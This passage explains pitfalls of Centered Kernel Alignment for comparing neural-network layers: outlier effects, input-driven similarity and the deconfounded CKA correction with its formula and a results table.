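An outlier in one layer can thus hide a near-perfect match, and an outlier in both can make unrelated layers look alike. With this many samples, the outlier has to be extreme to have either effect. Something like the second case has occurred in real networks. Nguyen and colleagues, cited by Davari and colleagues, found that a few dominant images caused the high CKA between the late layers of very large classifiers.

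Shuffling doesn't correct for a shared outlier. It moves the outlier to different rows in the two layers, so the shuffled scores are low and the original high score looks significant. Removing the samples with the largest activations and recomputing CKA is a better check.

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce higher or lower CKA values, and could change the values greatly with little effect on what the networks did. Ordinary training, however, doesn't optimize for CKA.

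### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks may also arrange samples alike because both preserve similarities already present in the inputs. Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, and the first layer of almost any network will give them similar activations. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this with 20 CIFAR-10 images in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to all the weights of a trained ResNet-18. The first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the first layers of the trained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

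Their correction removes the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs can explain. Let K₀ be the Gram matrix of the inputs, computed from the pixels, and K the Gram matrix of a layer. They subtract the multiple of K₀ that leaves the smallest remainder:

K − αK₀, where α = Σₛₜ (K₀)ₛₜKₛₜ / Σₛₜ (K₀)ₛₜ²

The remainder may no longer be a valid Gram matrix, so they remove its negative eigenvalues and rescale it. They do the same for the other layer and compute CKA from the two results. Suppose each layer's Gram matrix has a cosine of 0.9 with K₀ and the remainders are unrelated. The cosine between the two matrices is then 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, all of it due to the inputs, and it drops to 0 when K₀ is removed. The corrected measure is still invariant to rotations and isotropic scaling.

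After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. Cui and colleagues then compared an ImageNet classifier with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They expected the early layers to be more alike than those of random networks, which they made by either adding noise to trained weights or shuffling them. The table gives the percentage of the 50 pairs that scored clearly above random ones.

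| Block of layers | CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

In the last three blocks, neither measure found more than 2 percent. The correction made a large difference when the random networks came from added noise, and a much smaller one when they came from shuffled weights.

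Shuffling the samples can't replace this correction. It breaks the match between the two layers' inputs, so any similarity that both layers inherit from the inputs counts as above chance. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero for unrelated random networks that received the same inputs, but those inputs were random numbers, from which layers can inherit far less similarity than from photographs.

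The 0.99 accurately measures how similarly the two random layers arrange the 20 images, but it isn't evidence that the networks learned the same thing. The correction also removes similarity that training produced if it follows the similarity of the pixels.
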